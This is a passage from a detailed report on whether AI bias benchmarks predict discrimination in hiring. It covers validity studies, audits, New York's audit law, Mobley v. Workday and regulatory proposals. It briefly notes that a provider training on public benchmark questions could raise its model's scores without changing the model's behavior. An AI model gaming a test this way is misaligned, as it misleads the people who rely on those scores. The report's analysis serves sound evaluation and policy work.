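The treatment removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap but only about 5% of the average prediction gap. The prediction gap shrank in 16 of 18 comparisons. Arzaghi and colleagues report a significant improvement for the fine-tuned models (p = 0.019), but they used a sign test, which measures how often the gap shrank, not by how much. The two exceptions were both on German Credit, the smallest dataset, where Llama's gap rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points after fine-tuning.

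The Adult results suggest why the effect was so small. A simple statistical program that used no language model had a gap of 32.6 points on that dataset, and the untreated language models had gaps of 30 to 34 points. Most of the disparity therefore came from the records, in which men more often had high incomes, so correcting the model's associations about women and loans could not reduce the disparity much.

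The deployer's own work made more difference in one case, ACS Employment with the simple program making the predictions. The average gap there was 7.7 points. Treating the model alone reduced it to 6.3, adding copies of the training records with the person's sex switched reduced it to 7.1, and doing both reduced it to 1.5. The combination did little on Adult, so it isn't a general remedy, but the ACS Employment result suggests that a provider's improvement can reduce disparities more when a deployer builds on it.

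The untreated models also show that a bias score can rank models badly. Phi had the smallest stereotype gap of the three. Its average prediction gap was also the smallest (13.9 points) when it only converted records into numbers, but the largest (18.5 points) when it made the predictions itself. An insurer that chose Phi for its low score would have made the best or the worst choice, depending on how it used the model. Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments "do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship" between the two kinds of measure.

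### Why the studies disagree

The findings probably conflict partly because researchers adapted the models in different ways. Fine-tuning trains a model on new data, which can outweigh what it learned before. Arzaghi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger ones when people only wrote prompts or had the model summarize text. Deployers of today's general-purpose models mostly write prompts, so the older negative results may understate how much of a model's bias reaches its users. However, Lum and colleagues found no correspondence even without further fine-tuning, so prompting alone does not make a short test predictive.

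Correlational studies and experiments also measure different things. Models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else, all of which affect their disparities. The experiment changed one feature of a model and kept the rest the same. A real improvement of less than a point could be impossible to see among seven models whose disparities differ by several points for other reasons. On this reading, the findings of Lum and Arzaghi are compatible because stereotypes contribute something to later disparities, but too little for a benchmark to show which model will treat people most equally.

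The benchmarks are also incompatible with one another, according to *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023). If two upstream tests rank the same models differently, they can't both predict the same disparity well.

These studies all measured the "downstream" outcome on another dataset or writing task, not in an employer's actual hiring. The dissenters in *Washington v. Davis* objected that the police department had compared one written test with another, and much the same objection applies here.

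### Testing the claim that a model is unbiased

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced in measuring democracy or ideology. They recommend defining the concept, turning the definition into a procedure, applying the procedure to a chosen population, and then questioning whether the results mean what they seem to.

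A provider that wants to tell insurers its model is unbiased first has to define "unbiased". The word could mean that the model gives equally qualified applicants for clerical jobs the same rating regardless of race, sex or age, that it selects similar shares of each group, or that it predicts each group's performance equally well. BBQ uses a different concept, closer to "does not fall back on stereotypes when a text leaves a question open". Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to skip the definition. Crowdworkers for the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks received only a broad idea of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization counted.

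If the provider chooses the first definition, it then needs a test procedure, most obviously paired résumés with fixed instructions, a rating scale and a rule for combining the results. It also needs to say which jobs and applicants the résumés represent. Wallach and colleagues offer several ways to check the outcome, and four are especially useful here.

*Content validity* concerns whether the test covers what the definition covers. BBQ has poor content validity as a test of hiring because its stories are a few sentences long and state the two people's groups, while a résumé is pages long and usually contains only indirect signs of group membership. Anthropic also ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps absent with a bare prompt can appear with a realistic one.

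Content validity also depends on how a provider combines results. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% accuracy on BBQ, but its scores ranged from 81% on age to 100% on race. An insurer worried about older applicants would learn little from the average. *HALF* (2025) instead weights results by the severity of the harm, from 3 for severe to 1 for mild, although assigning uses to these categories involves "subjective judgment".

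*Convergent validity* is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same or a similar concept. Stereotype tests show some convergent validity. The models that Arzaghi and colleagues treated also improved on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, although the researchers had not trained them on either test. It is less clear that a stereotype test should agree with a test of decisions. *DeFrame* (2026) classifies BBQ as a test of representational harm (how a model portrays groups) and Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions as a test of allocational harm (who gets a job or a loan).

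A related check is *discriminant validity*, whether the score is independent of things it should not measure. BBQ may fail this check because a model that generally avoids naming anyone will be more accurate on ambiguous questions and less accurate on disambiguated ones. This tendency can carry over to hiring. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* reports 1,437 cases in which models treated two candidates equally in hiring and housing prompts despite an instruction to select one, and 46% of those answers mentioned demographics or discrimination. In these answers, the model may have been responding to signs that the prompt was about discrimination, which an ordinary résumé would not contain.

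The evidence is weakest for *predictive validity*, which here means whether bias scores predict the criterion, disparities in use. Providers do investigate predictive validity for other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that improvements on one health benchmark were "much more predictive" of improvements on the company's other internal tests than improvements on an older version of the benchmark were. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of prohibited content using de-identified conversations that resembled real traffic. Anthropic's discussion of BBQ includes no comparable check.

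A provider could simulate users to get closer to real conditions, but the simulation also needs validating. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also matched real results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A simulated applicant pool with the same fault could hide the disparity the provider was looking for.

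### Where the comparison with hiring tests fails

Caban applies the agencies' three categories for hiring tests to AI benchmarks. Content validity corresponds to content evidence, predictive validity to criterion-related evidence, and convergent and discriminant validity to construct evidence. The correspondence is close enough to be useful, but a benchmark for a general-purpose model lacks two things that a hiring test normally has.

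Fairness testing before release has no job analysis, because a provider has no list of future uses to analyze. Records of how people used the provider's previous model would be a partial substitute, and OpenAI's use of real traffic is a step toward this. These records would not include uses that the new model makes possible for the first time. They might also show that an insurer asked for a rating but not what the insurer did with it.

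People also disagree about which disparity a fairness test should predict. Employers argue about how to measure good work, but they generally agree that a hiring test should predict it. The choice of disparity can determine whether a model appears to have become fairer or less fair. When Arzaghi and colleagues treated Llama to reduce bias and fine-tuned it on German Credit, the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.6 to 8.4 points, but the difference in positive predictions more than doubled.

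Test security is a more familiar problem, which the National Academies committee also raised about the General Aptitude Test Battery. BBQ's questions have been public for years, and *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes using some of them to train a model and others to test it. A provider that trains on such questions may improve its model's score without changing much else about the model's behavior.

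### Claims that a score can support at release

A provider can accurately report its test results. Anthropic can say that Mythos 5.1 almost never named a person when BBQ's stories left the answer open, which is an improvement over a model that guesses according to stereotype. It can also use BBQ to check whether a new version has become worse, as long as it runs both versions the same way. This matters because when Anthropic updated its software for running BBQ before the September release, the scores of its earlier models shifted slightly.

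Bad scores are more informative than good ones. If a model chose the stereotyped person in 30% of the ambiguous stories, the provider would have found a definite fault and could fix it or warn deployers before anyone applied for a job. A score near zero only means that the model did not show this fault under the test conditions.

An insurer cannot use the score to predict its impact ratio, to judge whether the model's ratings relate to claims work, or to determine which of two good models will treat its applicants more equally. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have "limited insight into how upstream factors translate into downstream fairness impacts", and they want providers to fund research on this relationship.

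A proper criterion study would compare models' benchmark scores with the disparities that deployers later recorded for the same kind of decision. The study would need at least 44 models for a correlation of 0.30, about the average validity of the General Aptitude Test Battery, to be statistically significant. Few deployers will try that many models on one job, so providers would have to combine records from many employers. Those employers would first have to agree on which disparity to measure.

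## Audits and lawsuits over hiring tools in use

Companies sold software for scoring applicants well before the current language models appeared, so there is some record of what they disclose, what auditors find and what happens when rejected applicants sue. Most of this software is built only for hiring, which should make it easier to check than a general-purpose model, but outsiders have rarely obtained the evidence a personnel psychologist would ask for first.

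### What vendors publish

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes a search for validation studies among companies that sell pre-employment assessments. The researchers listed vendors with English-language websites, dropped those that did not assess applicants at the screening stage, and narrowed the remaining 45 to 18. In April 2019 they read each company's public material to see what kind of assessment it sold (questions, video interviews or games), what it disclosed about validation, and what it promised about bias. It was often unclear from the websites whether or how a vendor validated its assessments.

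A vendor can validate a product without publishing the study, and some probably show their studies to customers privately. But an applicant can't tell such a vendor from one that has no evidence.

Later reviewers have had similar trouble. For their 2026 review, Zhao and Wei searched companies' engineering pages, product announcements and annual reports. They accepted these as evidence of how a company designed its product, but not as independent evidence that the product works. They also used regulators' audits, which can reveal faults in daily operation but may omit the vendor's name and details of the model.

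Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published one such audit in November 2024. Some of the recruitment tools it examined inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking. A vendor that uses these inferences to check for bias can miss a disparity. For example, if a tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size, the impact ratio is 0.6. If the vendor mistakenly places 30% of each group in the other, it will calculate selection rates of 44% and 36%, a ratio of 0.82, and conclude that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

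### The pymetrics audit

Auditors can learn more when a vendor opens its code to them. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes such an audit of pymetrics, whose free toolkit had called a ratio of 0.80 a legal requirement. For each client, pymetrics had successful employees play a set of short computer games and trained a model to recognize people who played like them. Applicants then played the same games. Before a client could use a model, pymetrics tested it on earlier players of known sex and ethnicity, and adjusted any model that failed the four-fifths rule.

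Auditors from Northeastern University checked whether the code ran this test correctly, whether the models used demographic data as an input, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the safeguards. They concluded that pymetrics largely did what it claimed.

The auditors did not ask whether playing the games like a firm's current staff predicts good work, which is the main question in a validation study. They also did not follow real applicants through a client's hiring process. A model could therefore pass the audit while selecting people for a trait with no bearing on the job. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the eight people who wrote the paper worked there. The paper disclosed both facts, and a vendor's cooperation is hard to get otherwise. But the arrangement gave the company a say in what the auditors asked.

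Pymetrics built a separate model for each client and ran a defined test on it, so the auditors had a specific procedure to check. Auditors could not do the same for a general-purpose model before release, because its provider has no client models to test.

### New York City's audit requirement

New York City requires audits under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool in advance.

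The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor uses selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses each group's *scoring rate*, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate.

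The median is convenient because an auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's pass mark, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart. About 56% of the higher-scoring group and 44% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.79. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all applicants, it selects about 12.6% of the higher-scoring group and 7.4% of the other, a ratio of 0.59.

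The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes the sample larger, but it can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with many vacancies | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer with few vacancies | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
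| Both together | 80 of 500 (16%) | 127 of 500 (25%) | 1.59 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, but men look disadvantaged in the combined figures because most of the women applied to the employer with more vacancies. An applicant who reads only the combined ratio would draw the wrong conclusion about both employers.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law also requires no evidence of validity, so a tool that scored applicants at random would usually do well in the audit. The city leaves job-relatedness to other laws.

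*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. New York City's rules cover only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh every other factor in the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

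Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has had few occasions to impose them. New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Relying on complaints suits this law poorly because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

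### Mobley v. Workday

The most important lawsuit over these tools is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later.

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability apply to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. However, each law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. The central ruling on this point is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in which Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that theory. Her reasoning ran as follows:

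1. An employer can't escape the law by handing its hiring to another company. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the other company can itself be liable if it takes over a function that employers traditionally perform.
2. Rejecting applicants and deciding who gets an interview are such functions, and Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated them to its software.
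3. It makes no difference that software did the work. In an earlier case, a company that ran a pension plan was liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. If software were exempt, Lin wrote, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin replied with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college, but its customers don't. The customers would have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor were not liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

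She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is also not an agent when an employer sends rejections by email.

Lin dismissed two other theories, ruling that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them, and that Mobley had not shown that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

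Workday answered the disparate impact claim by arguing that its tools varied from employer to employer. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, since Mobley had been rejected by so many companies in different industries. That pattern was enough for an early ruling, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, but it is weak statistical evidence. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row. A platform of that size would have many such people of every race and age, and people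 who get an offer early are less likely to send 100 applications.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed for a nationwide group of applicants aged forty and over (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday said it does not recommend anyone, but Lin pointed to its own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She treated the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people as a single policy, and held that the question of whether that policy had a disparate impact on older applicants had one answer for the whole group.

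A personnel psychologist would be less sure of that, since impact ratios vary with each employer's applicants and cutoff. Lin acknowledged that employers gave the recommendations different weight, and said that this did not matter at a stage whose only consequence was to notify people that they could join. (The order came about three weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* noted, but Mobley's is a private suit.)

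In March 2026, Lin kept the age claims against Workday but dismissed claims under California law and the federal disability law (MLex, *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims*, 2026). The plaintiffs then revised their complaint, adding an allegation that Workday's tools used signs of ill health such as medical leave and interruptions in employment (HR Dive, 2026). On June 22, Lin let the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the suit as a class action.

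### The evidence in November 2026

Workday responded with two filings on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the class action, which Workday says would cover millions of applicants at hundreds of employers. The other seeks to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not decided whether any of the tools discriminates.

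The suit against Workday now challenges three features: Candidate Skills Match, a second that scores how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses which to turn on. If so, a single impact ratio for "Workday's AI" would average over several selection procedures and could mislead in the same way as the totals in New York's combined audits.

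The company also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is sensible, but most applications fail at any employer, so a list of rejections would look much the same in both groups even if the feature did harm older applicants. A better test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants' selection rates is wider at employers that use the feature.

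Nobody in the case currently seems able to make that comparison. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained does not include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Part of the reason, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, is that Lin refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and sits in separate accounts that Workday is not free to open. So even a vendor that sells hiring software directly to these employers may be unable to calculate an impact ratio for its own product, and the provider of a general-purpose model is even further from the hiring records.

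### Two steps up the chain

None of these rulings concerns a general-purpose model. If the insurer bought screening software from a vendor that built it on another company's model, the vendor could be the insurer's agent under Lin's reasoning, because the insurer would have handed it part of the hiring. The model's provider would look more like the spreadsheet company, since it sold access to the vendor but did not write the instructions or choose the rating scale, and may never have heard of the insurer.

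The comparison is imperfect, though, because a spreadsheet removes older workers only if someone sets it up to. If the vendor only tells the model to rate each applicant from 1 to 5 for the job, the model supplies nearly all of the judgment, and Lin emphasized who performs the hiring function rather than how. Strydom notes that the court has limited the theory to what Workday's own AI does and excluded criteria that employers choose. By that standard, the more a deployer leaves to the model, the stronger the argument for extending liability beyond the deployer.

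Lin's hypothetical about historically Black colleges also applies to the model's provider, which might know that its model marks down their graduates and tell neither the vendor nor the insurer. But the gap she identified concerns intentional discrimination. A disparate impact claim does not require intent, so a rejected applicant could still bring one against the insurer and, on Lin's theory, the vendor. Courts would therefore have less need to hold the provider liable in the ordinary case, where nobody knew of the fault.

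A provider is more legally exposed if it sells a hiring product, because its position is then much like Workday's. The case is harder when an insurer pastes résumés into an ordinary chatbot. No vendor stands between the insurer and the provider, but the provider has not agreed to do any hiring, and its terms of use may forbid employers from automating such decisions without human review.

A provider's location may also matter. According to Maatman and colleagues, Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Large model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California. A plaintiff from another state would still have to show that the provider was somebody's agent, but might not have to show that the job was in California.

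The EEOC supported the agency theory in a 2024 brief on Mobley's side. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the brief as taking a "novel position" on vendors' liability. No appeals court has yet reviewed the theory in this case, and another court could read "agent" more narrowly.

### State and European duties

California adopted a similar idea in employment regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They define an agent as anyone who exercises a traditional hiring function on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", including through an automated system. The word "indirectly" gives applicants some basis for suing a company further up the supply chain, though a court would still have to find that the company acted for the employer. Employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but they make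 it relevant evidence in a lawsuit, along with how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. A deployer therefore has a reason to test its own use of a model. A provider's general test would count for less because it would not cover the deployer's applicants.

New Jersey's civil rights agency says an employer can be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if another company designed the tool. In December 2025, the agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under state law. New York also expanded this kind of liability, and Illinois and Maryland wrote it into statute, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. In Connecticut, a law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, Mills reports.

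Colorado's 2024 AI act tried to divide the work more evenly by requiring both the developer and the deployer of a system used for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to document known risks, and deployers had to assess each system's impact every year. Those duties were to begin in February 2026. Legislators postponed them to the end of June, then in May 2026 replaced the act with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Under the new version, developers still have to supply documentation, and deployers mainly have to give people notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and a chance for human review. The new act drops the general duty of care, which was the clearest American attempt to make both developers and deployers look for discrimination before anyone complained.

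The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the duties of providers and employers. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider of such a system must examine its data for possible bias, document its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is in use.

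Providers of general-purpose models have different duties, which have applied since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these providers has to validate its model for hiring.

Under an article of the EU AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If a European insurer told a general chatbot to rank résumés, the insurer itself could take on the duties to examine data and document accuracy. This fits the logic of validation, because the insurer is the first party to know which job the chatbot is screening for. But the insurer did not train the model and can't inspect its training data. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the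 high-risk duties for employment systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Overrides and rejected applicants

Records of actual use show who applied, what cutoff the employer set, and what managers did with the model's advice, all of which a provider has to make up when testing before release. Managers' choices can matter as much as the model's ratings. Suppose a model rates 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women "strong", and a manager then interviews 36 of those men and 24 of those women. The impact ratio is 1 for the model's ratings, so a test before release would not have revealed a problem, but it is 0.67 for interviews. A careful manager can also correct a biased ranking, although under *Teal* this would not necessarily defeat a claim by someone the ranking had excluded.

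To separate the two effects, an employer has to keep three records for every applicant: the model's rating, the manager's decision and the applicant's group. The dispute over age data in *Mobley* suggests that many employers do not keep all three, or do not keep them together.

Even complete records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the insurer's model accepts 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and 40 of the 50 accepted in each group do good work. The impact ratio is 1, and the model looks equally accurate for both sexes. But if 10 of the rejected men and 30 of the rejected women would also have done good work, the model turned away 20% of the capable men and 43% of the capable women, and the insurer could not tell from its records.

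Occasionally, rejected applicants' work histories provide evidence of whether a hiring test judged them correctly. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) recalls an EEOC case against a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test it could not connect to the job. Many of the women had already worked successfully as truck drivers, which was evidence that the test was wrong about them. The company settled for $500,000.

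An employer could also collect such evidence deliberately, by hiring a few applicants at random from those the model would reject. If the insurer in the example hired ten rejected men and ten rejected women this way, it should expect about two of the men and six of the women to do well. That difference is not statistically significant in so small a sample, so the insurer would have to repeat the exercise for several years or share results with other employers that use the same model in the same way.

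## Proposals for assessing fairness across uses

Proposals for testing general-purpose models across many uses differ mainly in how they divide the work between the model's provider and employers, and in how much of it they call for before release. The provider knows how it trained the model, while employers know their jobs, their applicants and eventually how well the people they hired did the work.

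### Disclosure without a pass mark

Raman and colleagues want providers and deployers to gather and publish information, but they don't specify results that either must achieve. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness later, including which biases from the first stage of training remain after fine-tuning. Providers that can't afford this research would publish enough information for outsiders to do it. Providers would also disclose which companies use their models and in what fields.

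These proposals don't ask providers to remove every bias in advance. A model that can't produce racist language might also be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that kept people of certain races from buying a home.

Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how their systems personalize answers, and what they use the model for. They would also test for unfairness at three levels. If an insurer uses a model to transcribe job interviews, a model-level test would check whether the model makes more mistakes with some accents. A system-level test would check whether managers then turn down more applicants with those accents. A society-level test would examine the combined effect of many such systems.

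The society level matters because companies that share a model can all reject the same applicants. Suppose five insurers use five different screening tools, and each tool independently rejects 30% of capable applicants. Only about one capable applicant in 400 would be rejected by all five. If the insurers all used the same model with the same instructions and cutoff, the same 30% could be rejected everywhere. No insurer could see this in its own records, but a researcher who knew which companies used the model could look for it.

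Raman and colleagues also sort evaluations by whether they happen before or after deployment, use natural or synthetic data, and come from inside or outside the company. Benchmarks are internal tests on synthetic data before deployment, while incident reports are external evidence from real use. The researchers recommend combining different kinds of evaluation because no single kind covers every harm.

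New York City's audit law is a discouraging precedent for requiring disclosure without a standard. It sets no minimum impact ratio, and investigators found few published audits. Raman and colleagues concede that gathering information "is no guarantee of accountability", but they cite a few cases in which publicity led to change. For example, audits of predictive policing systems led to public outcry, and the systems were then suspended or substantially changed.

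The objection is weaker in hiring than in fields with no law on the subject, because Title VII already supplies a standard and plaintiffs often lack the facts to apply it. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't compare age groups because the plaintiffs' data did not include age. Disclosure could help there, but under the proposal deployers would report the social groups of their *users*. A rule for hiring would have to cover applicants instead, since they are the people at risk.

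The argument against a fixed 80% ratio also applies only to using one threshold for all of a model's uses. Raman and colleagues accept that legislators might set thresholds for a specific field.

### Calibration and validity by group

Raghavan and Kim want developers of hiring tools to do more testing before deployment, using their records of past workers. Developers would still run parity tests but would also report three other measures.

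*Predictive validity* is how accurate the model is overall. For yes-or-no decisions, developers would report its *precision* (the share of selected people who do good work) and *recall* (the share of good workers it selects) at the cutoff employers will use.

*Differential validity* is the difference in accuracy between groups. Suppose a developer runs its model on the old résumés of 200 clerks whose later work is on record:

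| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Did good work | 60 | 60 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Selected and did good work | 45 | 35 |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| Recall | 75% | 58% |

The impact ratio is 1, so the model passes every parity test, but it is much worse at recognizing good female clerks.

*Subgroup calibration* means that the same score predicts the same outcomes for each group. If 60% of men with a certain score do good work but 75% of women with that score do, the score underrates women. The National Academies committee similarly checked the General Aptitude Test Battery by comparing predictions for Black workers with their actual performance.

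Calibration can also mislead when used alone. Suppose that 60% of each sex do good work, and the model gives half the men a 90% chance of doing so, the other half 30%, and every woman 60%. If each figure matches the share of people in that group who do good work, the model is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. But it doesn't distinguish women who would do good work from those who wouldn't, and an employer with a cutoff of 70% would select half the men and no women. A parity test would reveal this difference in selection rates, which is a good reason to report all the measures together.

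All three depend on the outcome records being fair. Raghavan and Kim suggest fitting the best predictive model separately for each group. If the models differ dramatically, similar people from different groups may have received different ratings, which can indicate bias in the records. The method is well developed only for simple linear models.

General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because their providers usually have no records of job performance and no single outcome to collect. One insurer cares about errors, another about turnover. The same rating could be calibrated for one outcome but not for another. For example, among clerks rated 4 out of 5, equal shares of men and women might make few errors, but a larger share of the men might stay for two years because the shifts are hard to combine with childcare.

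A provider could still test its model on a few common uses, with records obtained from employers. Cruz and colleagues showed with census data that such a test is technically easy once the outcome data exist. The results would cover only the uses and outcomes the provider chose.

### Testing a sample of uses from each family

The Employment Service sorted 12,000 jobs into five families and relied on studies of about 500 of them. A provider could similarly group uses into families, test a sample from each and publish how much the results vary.

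The nearest detailed proposal is *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Each card describes one risk, including who could be harmed, how, what must happen for the harm to occur, and an example prompt and harmful answer. Assessors choose the cards that fit a planned use, manually try to make the model produce the harmful output, and record both failed and successful attempts. They can go through the full set for a general-purpose model with no particular use, although Derczynski and colleagues remark that models usually aren't used for everything.

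A card for hiring might describe a model that rates the same résumé differently under different names. The harm, a lost opportunity, would occur only if an employer used the ratings to decide whom to interview. The same card would apply to résumé screening at an insurer or a hospital, but not to drafting rejection letters. The cards group uses by what can go wrong, which is probably more useful for assessing fairness than grouping them by industry.

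The cards are weak as a tool for measuring disparities and more useful as a list of what to test. Derczynski and colleagues prefer human judgment to automated scores because automated tests make mistakes, go out of date and work best in widely used languages. These criticisms are fair, but a provider needs many paired cases, not one bad answer, to tell whether a model treats two groups differently on average.

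Providers could use the methods of validity generalization to judge whether a model's fairness results are similar across a family of uses. Suppose a provider takes 20 job advertisements for clerical work and tests the model on 1,000 pairs of résumés for each. The résumés in a pair are identical except that one has a White name and the other a Black name. On average, the model shortlists White names 1 percentage point more often, and the gaps for the 20 jobs have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model shortlists only one of the two candidates in about 10% of pairs, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. Subtracting the variances gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the real differences between jobs have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The gap for about 90% of similar jobs would then lie between 1.8 points in favor of Black names and 3.8 points in favor of White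 names.

An employer learns more from that range than from the average. The range can also be used to test the grouping. If gaps vary as much within families as between them, the families do not help predict the gap in a new use.

Existing studies suggest that the direction of bias can carry over widely within hiring, but that its size is less consistent. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 US occupations. The models favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones, and these effects appeared in every model family and across the occupations. However, Castleman and colleagues found a large racial gap for nurse practitioners in a model with smaller gaps elsewhere, and Karvonen and Marks created gaps by adding a company description to the prompt.

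The disability result also shows that a provider has to sample groups of people as well as uses, because a test that varied only names would have missed the penalty.

Choosing the sample of uses is the hardest part. Only two of Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions were about job offers, too few to estimate variation within hiring. Drawing uses at random from records of how customers used the previous model would be better, though it would miss new uses. Even the National Academies committee, which had a list of the jobs, could not say how well the Employment Service's sample represented them.

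### Validation by the employer

Industrial psychologists would have the employer conduct the main study. In 2023 their professional body, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), recommended that AI-based assessments produce scores that are fair and unbiased, clearly related to the job, accurate in predicting performance, and consistent when someone is assessed again. It also recommended that developers document their decisions so that others can check them.

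These are the ordinary requirements for a hiring test. According to a statement on the EEOC's website, much of the profession's own principles for such tests matches the Uniform Guidelines and also applies to AI-based assessments. Decades of practice with conventional tests support the approach, but they don't show that today's models meet the requirements. In tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, for instance, GPT-6 Luna's shortlists changed too much between runs to count as consistent.

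A provider can measure consistency, describe its tests and keep a version of the model available long enough for a study to finish, but the employer has to supply the job analysis, the applicants and the performance records. If another employer has already studied a similar job using the same version and instructions, the employer may be able to rely on that study instead of running a new one, an approach called transported validity.

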